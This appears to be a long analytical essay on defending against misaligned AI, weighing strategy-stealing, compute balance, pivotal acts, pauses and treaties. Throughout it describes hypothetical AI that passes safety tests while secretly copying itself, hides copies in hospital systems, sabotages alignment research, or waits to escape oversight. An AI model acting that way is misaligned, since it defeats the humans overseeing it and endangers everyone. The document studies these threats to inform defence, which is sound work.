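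### Can defenders copy the attacker?

A misaligned AI might gain influence by making money, buying computers and winning allies. People with their own AI could do the same. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) generalized this into the assumption that whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size can use an analogous one to gain similar influence.

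The name comes from game theory. If the second player at noughts and crosses had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. An extra move never hurts in this game, so the first player would win too. Both players can't win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

For AI, the argument depends on who holds the resources. Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of them and people control 99%. The people could be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI does, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so people should keep about 99% of it.

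The assumption that defenders can counter an escaped AI by copying its strategy is weakest for the attacks that people fear most. Copying works well if the AI is buying computers, but badly if it releases a virus, because people need food and air and can catch diseases, while an AI needs only machines and electricity. Ninety-nine defending groups with the same virus would gain nothing by releasing it too.

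In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, raised the problem of human mistakes. Suppose a man plans to sell his data centre to a company that secretly works for the misaligned AI. His own AI may let him if it defers to him, while the misaligned AI has no owner to hold it back. People may also fail to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it.

Christiano replied that people could give their AI a broad instruction, such as to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai objected that Christiano's case for safety had relied on much narrower requests, such as arranging an appointment. Christiano said those requests described steps in training. He added that the finished AI would learn from an even smarter one and would know as much as any misaligned AI about which resources were worth having.

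That answers Dai only if the training works, and even then people may not follow good advice. Christiano himself worried that people would hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. I think Dai was right to suggest treating strategy-stealing as a goal to work towards. He wrote that if the goal is too hard to reach, people would do better to seek an overwhelming lead or get governments to work together to prevent misaligned AI.

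### If defenders hold most of the computing power

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive a misaligned superintelligence. His example is North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. With its present weapons, it might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. Barak concludes that the damage a misaligned agent can do depends on how powerful it is relative to others. He accepts that a lone superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed.

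He treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides its uses into attack, defence and ordinary business. As long as far more of it goes to defence than to attack, he thinks people can keep order much as they do now. A given amount of computing power may help attackers more than defenders, but that advantage is limited, so defenders should be able to make up for it by having enough extra computing power. He later explained that he meant a lead like America's over North Korea, not America's over Russia.

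Each side's share of computing power could change quickly. Suppose defenders control 10% of the world's total, the hostile AI controls 0.1% and ordinary businesses have the rest. Defenders have 100 times as much as the AI. If the AI breaks into machines with a twentieth of the businesses' computing power, its share rises to about 4.6%, and defenders have only about twice as much.

Some of the defenders' machines might also end up under the attacker's control. If 60% of them run copies of the same misaligned model, the attacker could have 6.1% of all computing power and the defenders only 4%, without any break-ins. Defenders therefore need to know which of their own systems they can rely on, as well as how many computers they have.

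One reader of Barak's post doubted that the strongest systems would be aligned, because companies that align their AI will move more slowly. Barak answered that alignment makes AI more useful, so companies will have good reason to invest in it. But customers can pay only for the behaviour they see, and an AI that is waiting for a chance to escape human control may be extremely helpful until then.

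The comparison with North Korea is also only partly reassuring. Other countries have contained North Korea, but they didn't stop it from building nuclear weapons. Its leaders live in one place and expect retaliation if they use those weapons, whereas a misaligned AI with copies in 40 countries might have much less reason to fear retaliation.

Barak also questions whether a lack of intelligence limits attackers. He thinks more intelligence would often have helped the victims of large attacks, such as Pearl Harbor and 9/11, and that better foresight might have persuaded the attackers not to strike, since the attacks usually failed to advance their aims. This is a good point about people, but a misaligned AI with excellent foresight might wait until it could win.

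### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed that people might win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than humans, but he disputed Barak's claim that wiping out humanity would still be extremely hard. He gave the example of mirror bacteria, which immune systems might not recognise because their molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life.

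Greenblatt thought that roughly 50 experts with ten years and plenty of money could in principle build such bacteria if nobody stopped them, and that a deliberate release would probably kill most people. Another reader thought that the bacteria would be too hard to build and that people could eventually counter them.

Barak answered that defenders can outnumber attackers. If 5,000 experts prepare for what 50 are trying to do, he wrote, "I think we have a good shot". He also expected that killing 99% of people would be at least ten times as hard as killing 90%. In an emergency, governments could keep people at home for months and hand out gas masks, measures that the response to COVID-19 had made easier to imagine.

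Greenblatt wasn't persuaded. He thought defenders might for a time need well over 100 times the attackers' effort, which would make 5,000 experts too few. Drug companies could make antibiotics against mirror bacteria, but these wouldn't save most large plants, so people would run out of food. Keeping everyone indoors might not help much either.

He also thought the last survivors would be easier to defeat than Barak supposed. If an AI with 0.1% of the world's resources destroyed 99.95% of everyone else's, it would have about twice the resources of all its remaining opponents combined. Barak said he wasn't an expert in biology and found it hard to argue about such cases. He agreed that it would be no comfort if an attack killed only 90% of people.

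Greenblatt made the stronger argument about biology, though he admitted that American intelligence agencies might easily stop this particular plot if they tried. That concession matters a lot because finding a laboratory is much easier than saving the world's crops. Barak's majority of computing power would do the most good if defenders used it to find such plots early.

Barak expects well-behaved AI systems to discover each dangerous technology first, which would give people time to prepare. Another reader pointed out that this would have to happen every time. If ten such technologies appear and defenders have an independent 95% chance of being ready for each, they have only about a 60% chance of being ready for all ten.

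### Would people let a good AI act?

The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more pessimistic in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do almost any mental task. Byrnes argues that in many scenarios powerful good AIs would fail to stop bad ones, because attack can be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AIs, and defenders may lack resources. He doubts that better computer security, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough.

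Attackers have an advantage in biology, as the mirror bacteria show, but defenders can also benefit from being able to attack. An escaped AI has to run on machines that need electricity, cooling and network connections, all of which people can cut. Cutting them won't work if the AI has hidden thousands of copies in computers that hospitals depend on, which is a good reason to find an escaped AI early.

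Trust may be the harder problem. Suppose a defensive AI warns officials that a hostile system has entered a data centre and tells them to cut the power within ten minutes. They can't check its reasoning in that time. A misaligned AI that wanted to remove a rival might give the same advice, so hesitating would be reasonable.

Officials could approve some actions in advance, as Drexler suggested. They might let the AI disconnect any server for an hour, because people can reverse that and a mistake would do fairly little harm. They would be much less willing to let it destroy machines or attack another country's network. An attacker who knew this would try to create situations in which only the drastic actions would work.

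Defenders also have to obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an online post about a world with several powerful AIs, considers which kind of organisation might run a defensive AI:

| Who runs the defensive AI | What it could lawfully do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A security company | Protect its clients' systems | It can do little outside them |
| The police | Stop an AI that breaks the law | They have to wait for a crime, on their own territory |
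| An army | Act against foreign systems | The other country may treat this as an act of war |
| A security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | Discovery could lead to a wider conflict |

The post also considers an AI that runs a state. Such an AI would have the widest powers, but people might find it almost as alarming as the attacker.

A misaligned AI can steal money, hack into servers and bribe people. The post grants that defenders have lawful advantages, including public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, but I think it makes the legal limits on defenders sound tighter than they are. In January 2024, for example, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used court orders to remove malware from hundreds of privately owned American routers that Chinese state hackers were using. Courts can move quickly and authorise action on other people's machines. But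 these orders covered only routers in the United States, and an escaped AI could be running on computers in other countries.

The law also restricts repairing software and disconnecting one's own machines much less than it restricts counterattacking. A defence that relies mostly on these two measures could be useful without breaking any law.

### One weak point, or several steps?

The multipolar post proposes that if attackers can win in one domain, such as hacking or biology, and that victory is enough for a takeover, strong defences everywhere else won't help. It calls this the "single domain theorem". The post estimates that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, and that the balance in persuasion is unclear. It calls these estimates speculative.

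The theorem is true almost by definition, so the argument is about whether any single domain is enough. In the post's example, an AI escapes from training, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. This attack requires hacking, persuasion and control of a weapon. Better isolation, a suspicious employee or a weapon with no network connection could each have stopped it.

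A longer scenario in the post shows how this might work. An AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests, then secretly copies itself into other systems and breaks into the controls of its partners' warehouses. One monitoring system detects unusual encrypted traffic, and another detects that the AI is using too much computing power. A crisis team with its own AI advisers connects the two warnings, isolates the servers and has LogiCore-7 shut down.

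The scenario is fictional, and it favors the defenders after the first failure. The AI moves slowly and can't fool either monitor, and people act on the warnings in time. But it shows that defenders may be able to stop an attack by blocking any one of its steps, whereas the usual complaint is that an attacker needs only one flaw to succeed.

If a takeover requires five steps and defenders have an independent 30% chance of blocking each one, the AI completes all five about 17% of the time. If the chance of blocking each step is 60%, the AI succeeds about 1% of the time.

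These odds apply to one attempt. An AI that could try ten different routes, each with a 17% chance, would succeed at least once about 84% of the time. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt exposes the AI. It gets only one try if people find and shut down every copy after the first failure, but it may get ten if they close one account and assume they have dealt with the problem.

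The post also suggests that a misaligned AI might attack too early, perhaps because it expects its developer to replace it within months and prefers a small chance of success to none. If defenders survived, they would learn how such an attack works from a weaker opponent, an opportunity they wouldn't have if the AI were more patient.

Some attacks have too few steps for defensive AI to help much. For example, once an AI has persuaded someone to release a pathogen, the only thing left to block may be the infections.

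### Capable enough to help, not yet able to overpower us

It may be too late to stop a very capable AI once it has escaped, but people could use less dangerous AI to prepare beforehand. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes using AI to align new systems, judge how dangerous they are, and hold back development when necessary.

His list includes several defences against an escaped AI. People could use AI to watch for the escaped AI's activity, detect manipulation, develop better tests and vaccines, and repair software so that the escaped AI has fewer machines to break into. Ordinary AI systems might also compete with it for money and influence, though he doubts that safety efforts should focus on this. The multipolar post gives a good reason for doubt: honest competitors won't occupy the criminal markets where an escaped AI could steal what it needs.

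AI could also help people forecast dangers from AI and negotiate agreements about it between companies or countries. It might help inspectors check compliance with those agreements without seeing the parties' secrets. These uses would matter even if defenders could never beat an equally capable opponent, because they might prevent such an opponent from appearing.

Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the other, safe AI helps people make the next generation safe. The second loop has to keep up with the first, or give people the means to slow it down.

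The best time to do this work is in what he calls the "sweet spot", when AI can radically improve our defences but has no real way to overpower humanity. How capable AI can become before it leaves the sweet spot depends partly on those defences.

Suppose we could measure AI capability on a single scale, where AI becomes very useful for safety at 60 and could overpower us at 70. If capability rises by ten points a year, we have a year in which AI is very useful for safety but can't yet overpower us. Better defences might raise the level at which AI could overpower us to 80, giving us two years. But if AI research speeds up and capability rises by 40 points a year, even this wider range lasts only six months.

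This is why the timing of any stop matters. If everyone stops at 50, researchers gain time but get much less help from AI. If everyone stops at 85, they get excellent help from systems that could overpower them, and their safety depends on those systems not using that power. On these invented numbers, the best place to stop would be between 60 and 80, preferably with a margin for measurement error.

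That argument assumes that people can sustain a stop for only a limited time, which Carlsmith doesn't think is clearly true. An early stop might make a later one easier by giving governments practice and building the means of inspection. He also thinks people are right to be suspicious of anyone who plans to race toward dangerous AI and promises to stop just before reaching it.

Carlsmith accepts that the sweet spot may not exist, because an AI might become able to overpower us before it becomes very useful for safety. He also accepts that development might pass through the sweet spot too fast. One reader objected that developers have different limits and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. If a careful company stays at a capability level of 65 while a careless one goes to 90, the careful company has only made its own AI safer to work with. Its best hope is to use that AI to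 build defences that protect everyone before the other company's AI escapes.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of safe AI. In this research, AI systems propose ways to make other systems safe, run experiments and interpret the results. He thinks it would be foolish to give up on this now, since AI will probably do a growing share of the research that makes systems more capable. If safety research still depended on people, it could soon fall far behind.

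He lists three serious objections. People may be unable to tell whether the AI's research is any good. An AI that seeks power may do excellent work on new capabilities while secretly sabotaging the safety research. And an AI capable enough to help may already be capable enough to overpower us.

Some critics therefore think people have to make radical progress on alignment themselves before AI can safely help. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, go further and think people would first need to enhance their own intelligence. This would take a long time, so it would also require a long global pause.

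In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten failures chosen as targets. This is encouraging for research on known failures. It is weaker evidence about a misaligned AI whose worst failure nobody has noticed, because nobody could choose that failure as a target. Fixing known failures could even make things worse if it led people to trust a system that still had an unknown one.

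Barak wants to use AI for safety research too, but he doesn't think an "AI scientist" will solve the problem for us. He expects no clear gap between the arrival of expert AI researchers and the widespread use of powerful agents, so that companies will already be running many dangerous systems by the time an AI is superhuman at safety research.

He also doubts that defenders lack only one brilliant idea. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used it in 2020. Similarly, an AI could discover a better way to monitor agents, but companies might take years to adopt it.

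Barak proposes devoting a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety at all times. This seems wiser than saving safety work for a period that may never come, and it is compatible with Carlsmith's plan, since people can do more of that work whenever the AI becomes more useful. Neither has shown that companies would set aside enough computing power, and a company that devotes a fifth of it to safety has to compete with one that devotes almost none.

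### Using one AI to stop all the others

Some people have concluded that gradual defence is hopeless and that a trustworthy AI would have to prevent every dangerous one. They call this a "pivotal act", a single action that makes humanity's future much safer. The best-known example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who suggested an AI that could "burn all GPUs", the chips companies use to train most AI systems.

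Yudkowsky argues that stopping one company isn't enough, because somebody else, perhaps an open-source project, would destroy the world a year later. He thinks any AI powerful enough to stop everyone else would also be dangerous. Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agrees that it would be, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if stopping everyone else requires a dangerous AI, no single institution should plan to do it.

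Critch worries most about the plan's effects before anyone carried it out. Other AI companies would fear that the company planning it might destroy the world by mistake, and would race to act first. That company would also need employees willing to destroy other people's property and violate national borders. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might copy the AI and use it against the company.

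These objections are strong even if the AI is perfectly aligned with its makers. Rivals and foreign governments couldn't confirm this, and a government that expected an attack on all its chips might strike first. Keeping the plan secret would avoid some of these problems, but only until the plan leaked.

Critch thinks many institutions could reach the same result by each doing part of the work. In his example, which he admits needs many improvements, states and companies make the internet far more secure and install devices that can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment running a rogue AI. One country might design the devices and another might install its own. No single organisation would then have to change the whole world, or frighten everyone by preparing to do so.

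Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Critch's post that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He wrote that he had talked about burning chips "to be frank about these things being scary". Another commenter pointed out that a program able to recognise a rogue AI would be complicated, so the rogue AI could probably hack it. A false alarm could also shut down a hospital or set off a device in another country.

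Yudkowsky is right about the devices, but many other useful measures don't need a world government. Carlsmith describes "a pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which many people each improve safety a little. A bank that repairs its software, for example, removes one place for an escaped AI to hide, even if no other bank does. Such measures may not be enough against an AI as capable as its defenders, but they are still worth having because they don't require anyone to build an AI that could take over the world and trust it not to.

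## What would a ban or a pause cost, and what would it gain?

Companies can keep building more dangerous AI even if banks are better defended, which is why many people want governments to ban, pause or slow that work. Very few of them want to stop all AI. The downsides of a ban depend on which systems it covers, and the main proposals differ widely on that.

### What the proposals would forbid

The strictest proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI made with present methods would kill everyone. The book's website offers *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI researchers, then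 set out a similar agreement, which the United States and China would sign first.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, is much shorter. It calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatures. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, makes a more detailed proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2023).

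AI companies and their staff have made milder proposals. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dario Amodei followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in September and a second part in November.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What AI it would keep | How governments would enforce it |
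|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above a low limit, and research that makes training much more efficient | Current applications and narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis | Inspections, control of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence, until its two conditions hold | Everything else | It doesn't say |
| Aguirre | AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people all at once | Powerful tools under human control | Limits on computing power, liability and safety rules |
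| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Everything | It asks for research into how to do so |
| Amodei | Progress that outruns safety work, and models that fail tests | Everything else | Outside evaluators in each company, then laws and agreements |

The MIRI agreement is the only one of these that would forbid systems much weaker than today's. It would ban any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than a tenth of what GPT-4's training took. Companies could give an existing model up to 10²³ operations of further training. Training above 10²² operations would need monitoring, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

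Countries would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. The limits on chips and on training support each other. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them would have to run at full speed for two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Someone with a small secret cluster could pass the monitoring threshold in a week, but training a forbidden model would be very slow.

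These limits apply to how much training a system gets, whatever its purpose. The annotated treaty presumes that anyone who breaks them is trying to build superintelligence. Its notes say that its definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude spellcheckers. But MIRI's version lets the treaty organisation authorise some specialised training, including for narrow safety or medical purposes, which leaves room for defensive tools.

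The employees' letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing AI development, but it doesn't call for a pause. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this would prepare people to slow down later without changing the pace now.

Amodei rejects a stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants outside evaluators to have the same access as an employee, and a law that would, among other things, limit how fast companies use AI to improve AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026). If each generation took six months to build, a 14-day wait would add at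 most 8% to that time, and a 90-day wait at most half. The actual delay would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the older model.

Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller experiments continued, and that OpenAI responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and permanently ban superintelligent AI.

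### Whom the cost argument affects

Most of these proposals would still allow some advanced AI, so the argument that rejecting all of it would leave people less safe doesn't refute them. Someone who signed the Statement on Superintelligence can consistently want hospitals to use today's best models. Aguirre wants people to close off uncontrollable AI, but he also writes in *Engineering the future* that they should "build many other forms of AI". He might even accept Drexler's AI services, if each one really did a single task and left decisions to people.

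The cost argument applies more to the MIRI agreement, but what defenders would lose depends heavily on when countries sign. If countries had signed in 2023, defenders would not have had the models that found thousands of software flaws in 2026. If they signed now, defenders could probably keep those models and would lose only the defences that need better ones. Attackers would also keep the models they have, including GLM-5.3, whose parameters anyone could download before any treaty existed.

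The argument applies most strongly to people who would reject every capable model, with no exception for defence and no conditions under which they would change their minds. PauseAI's slogan against building the technology "in the first place" can sound like that position, although the group campaigns against the most powerful systems.

### What stopping would cost

Amodei argues that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among our best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. We would probably lose the most from a ban or pause where existing AI isn't good enough, such as in writing proofs for large, old programs or finding a vaccine against an unusually difficult virus. Development might also stop before AI is much use for alignment research, which is why Carlsmith cares about the period when AI can help but can't overpower us. A ban or pause wouldn't affect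 masks, backups or most known software repairs.

A pause could also do harm unrelated to defence by delaying medical treatments. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year pause delayed treatments that would have saved a million people. With about eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points. It is therefore hard to reject a pause on medical grounds alone if you think it would noticeably reduce the risk of extinction, though this calculation gives no reason to pause if you think the pause would fail.

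Rivals who don't comply with a ban or pause are a bigger problem than criminals. Criminals rarely have the money to train a leading model, so they rely on models that companies sell, publish or fail to protect. If companies stop developing better models, criminals will eventually stop getting them. But a government with its own data centres could keep developing them in secret, and might end up with an AI that nobody else could match.

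MIRI answers that inspectors would know where to look, because advanced chips come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them and only ASML produces the machines TSMC needs. MIRI concedes that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds a year, then in about two years 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 10²⁵ today. The agreement therefore restricts research too. But an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, and a researcher may find a more efficient method while working on something permitted.

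A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold a year, and chip factories keep working through a two-year pause. The first run afterwards could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. Without the pause, companies would probably have built models of intermediate size and might have noticed a problem in one of them.

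This is a good objection to a pause that stops training but not chip production. It is weaker against MIRI, whose agreement covers chip factories, and against Aguirre, who would limit computing power directly. Governments could also raise the limit in small steps when the pause ended. The objection hardly matters for Anthropic's delay, since six weeks of growth at that rate is only about 17%.

### What stopping would gain

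Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said the industry may have to slow down to give society time to "harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). MIRI also wants to use the time to make critical infrastructure more resilient. Many of the necessary defences already exist, but people haven't installed them.

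A pause without money for open-source maintainers would leave most of the 4,458 flaws still open on Anthropic's dashboard unrepaired. At their recent rate, maintainers would repair about 135 during a six-week pause and about 1,080 in a full year. If governments also paid for three times as much repair work, maintainers might repair 3,240 in a year.

A successful pause would also leave defenders with fewer dangerous systems to face. After the Hugging Face attack, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. Defenders wouldn't have to stop agents that capable if nobody built them. This would protect people even against kinds of attack that defenders haven't thought of, whereas a better virus scanner or a safer vaccine factory protects against only one kind.

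A ban or a pause would also make people less dependent on a defence that might fail. A faulty monitoring system puts a hospital at much less risk if no attacker can exploit the fault.

Amodei thinks the extra time is worth more now than it was in 2023, when an earlier open letter called for a pause. He compares studying alignment in the models of 2023 to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and he thinks another year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This seems right, and it means some of the dangerous progress since 2023 also made safety research more useful.

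The case for slowing down is strongest if AI is about to speed up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses *r*, the returns to research effort, to judge whether it will. Suppose AI does all the research. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce, so progress slows. If *r* is 1, progress stays steady, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates.

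They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch. At that speed, AI would advance as much in those two weeks as it now does in almost five months. The data behind these estimates are limited, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the acceleration. Chan and colleagues expect that defenders could keep up best in computer security, where both sides can work at digital speed, and least in areas such as biology.

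### How each side can answer the other

People who favour defence can argue that if one country breaks a ban, the others will have weaker tools for defending themselves against a dangerous AI. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which MIRI modelled parts of its agreement, probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. *A Draft of a Treaty* treats a single superintelligence as comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange, so by that standard even one such failure would be too many. A country could also leave MIRI's agreement on 12 months' notice, although the other members could use that year to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

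Supporters of a ban can reply that defence also has to succeed against every dangerous AI, in every country, while those AIs keep improving. A ban that fails after eight years still gives people eight years to repair software and study alignment. Companies that offer to build a defence must first build and test capable models, and the incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

That reply is strong if countries use the eight years well and keep some defensive work going, but much weaker if they assume the ban will hold and let everything else lapse. A good defence also doesn't require anyone to race ahead, since most of the repairs on Anthropic's list need people more than they need a stronger model.

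### When defence becomes a reason to race

The need for defence can justify almost any new model. If a rival might build a dangerous AI, a company can say that it needs a better model to protect people, and the rival can say the same. One of Amodei's reasons against a pause is the risk that authoritarian states will build AI first. He describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which it shows that careful practices work and competitors copy them, and he denies that it is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

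Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging a race to superintelligence as well as a race on safety. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still influence others. This criticism is fair and weakens the argument that safety requires Anthropic to be in front, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should leave the field.

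Companies that want to slow down face what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma, since each may gain by continuing while the others wait. The dilemma is less severe if they really believe that the race could kill everyone. A company that prefers a shared slowdown to winning the race needs only good evidence that the others have slowed too, which is a reason to want outside evaluators. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the companies to agree immediately on a pacing framework. Amodei says some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

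Countries face a security dilemma. What one country does to protect itself looks threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. AI makes this worse because much of it is dual use. A model that can find every flaw in American hospital software can probably find flaws in Chinese power stations. Neither government can reliably tell how the other will use such a model, and intentions can change after an election or a coup.

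In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre lists four ways the race could end: people stop it by agreement or outside force, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy one another's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He argues that a very powerful AI would alarm rivals whether or not its makers could control it, because an uncontrolled AI would threaten everybody and a controlled one would threaten its makers' enemies, who would be strongly tempted to steal or destroy it.

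He goes too far in concluding that, without an agreement, the race ends in catastrophic war or victory for AI. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union built its own bomb instead of attacking. Still, a government that expected to lose all its power within months might take much larger risks. Chan and colleagues also worry that a rapid jump in AI could tempt rivals to strike first, though they note that progress in areas that favour defence could make relations more stable.

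Calling for a slowdown can cause alarm too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to coordinate with China but also supports restricting its access to advanced chips. China's state-run Global Times called his plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Both assume that a slowdown would help the other side.

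Defences that can't be turned into weapons would be less alarming. If the United States fixes a widely used open-source library and publishes the fix, Chinese hospitals can install it too. Masks and air filters don't threaten anyone. The September arrangement for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other is also useful, since either can warn the other about an escaped agent without disarming first.

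### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to live with this rivalry in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain overwhelming control through AI, and that each can stop the other by sabotage. A country might first spy on a rival's AI project, then secretly interfere with its training, and finally attack its data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter governments from trying to gain dominance.

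*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that countries deter each other's dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. To make the threat safer, it recommends that countries agree in advance how attacks might escalate and build data centres far from cities. It also recommends that they keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and make more of their own chips. Under MIRI's plan, by contrast, countries may use force only in an emergency or after alternatives have failed, and the treaty's leading members review whether an attack was justified.

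The main criticism is that nobody can clearly tell when a rival has gone too far. A training run for superintelligence may look much like one for an office assistant or a defensive AI, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Suppose two countries each carry out ten large training runs a year, and each country has a 2% chance of mistaking any one of the other's runs for a bid for dominance. The chance of at least one such mistake in a year is then about 33%. A country could also hide its project or spread it over many sites, and an attack might only delay it.

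Deterrence by sabotage could still discourage an obvious attempt to take over the world, but it protects much less against a misaligned AI that escapes from a project rivals thought was harmless.

### Defence that watches everyone

Strong defences can create their own danger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been good or mixed, but one day we may draw a black ball, an invention that destroys civilisation by default. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from simple materials. Enough people would probably have wanted to use one that ordinary policing couldn't have saved many cities.

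If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, about 800 of the world's eight billion people would, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom thinks a world like that could be stable only with extremely effective preventive policing and much stronger global government. His most extreme example is a device that everyone wears, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors for signs of an attack.

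He presents this as a possibility to examine and is well aware that a government could abuse it. The abuse would be hard to reverse, because the same system that finds a terrorist in his laboratory can also find people planning a protest. Defensive AI would make surveillance much cheaper, since a state would no longer need millions of human informers.

A ban also needs monitoring, but mostly of chips and factories, which is less intrusive than watching everyone, at least while training a dangerous model takes a large data centre. If better methods let people train one on a few home computers, inspectors would have to look in many more places. The treaty organisation would also have a lot of power. In MIRI's version, the United States and China would start as the only members of its Executive Council, so other countries would depend on two rivals agreeing.

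Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every AI company except its favourite. Giving powerful models only to approved defenders carries a similar risk, because the company providing the models chooses the defenders.

### Decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants protection that doesn't put anyone in charge. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* he called this "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defensive, though he also uses it for decentralised, democratic and differential. D/acc is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but adds the condition that the protective technology should leave power widely spread.

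Buterin wants faster progress on things like clean indoor air, vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge whether information is true. He thinks societies are freer when defence is easy, and cites Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people resist larger powers. A village that can filter its own air doesn't need to trust a distant government to find every dangerous laboratory.

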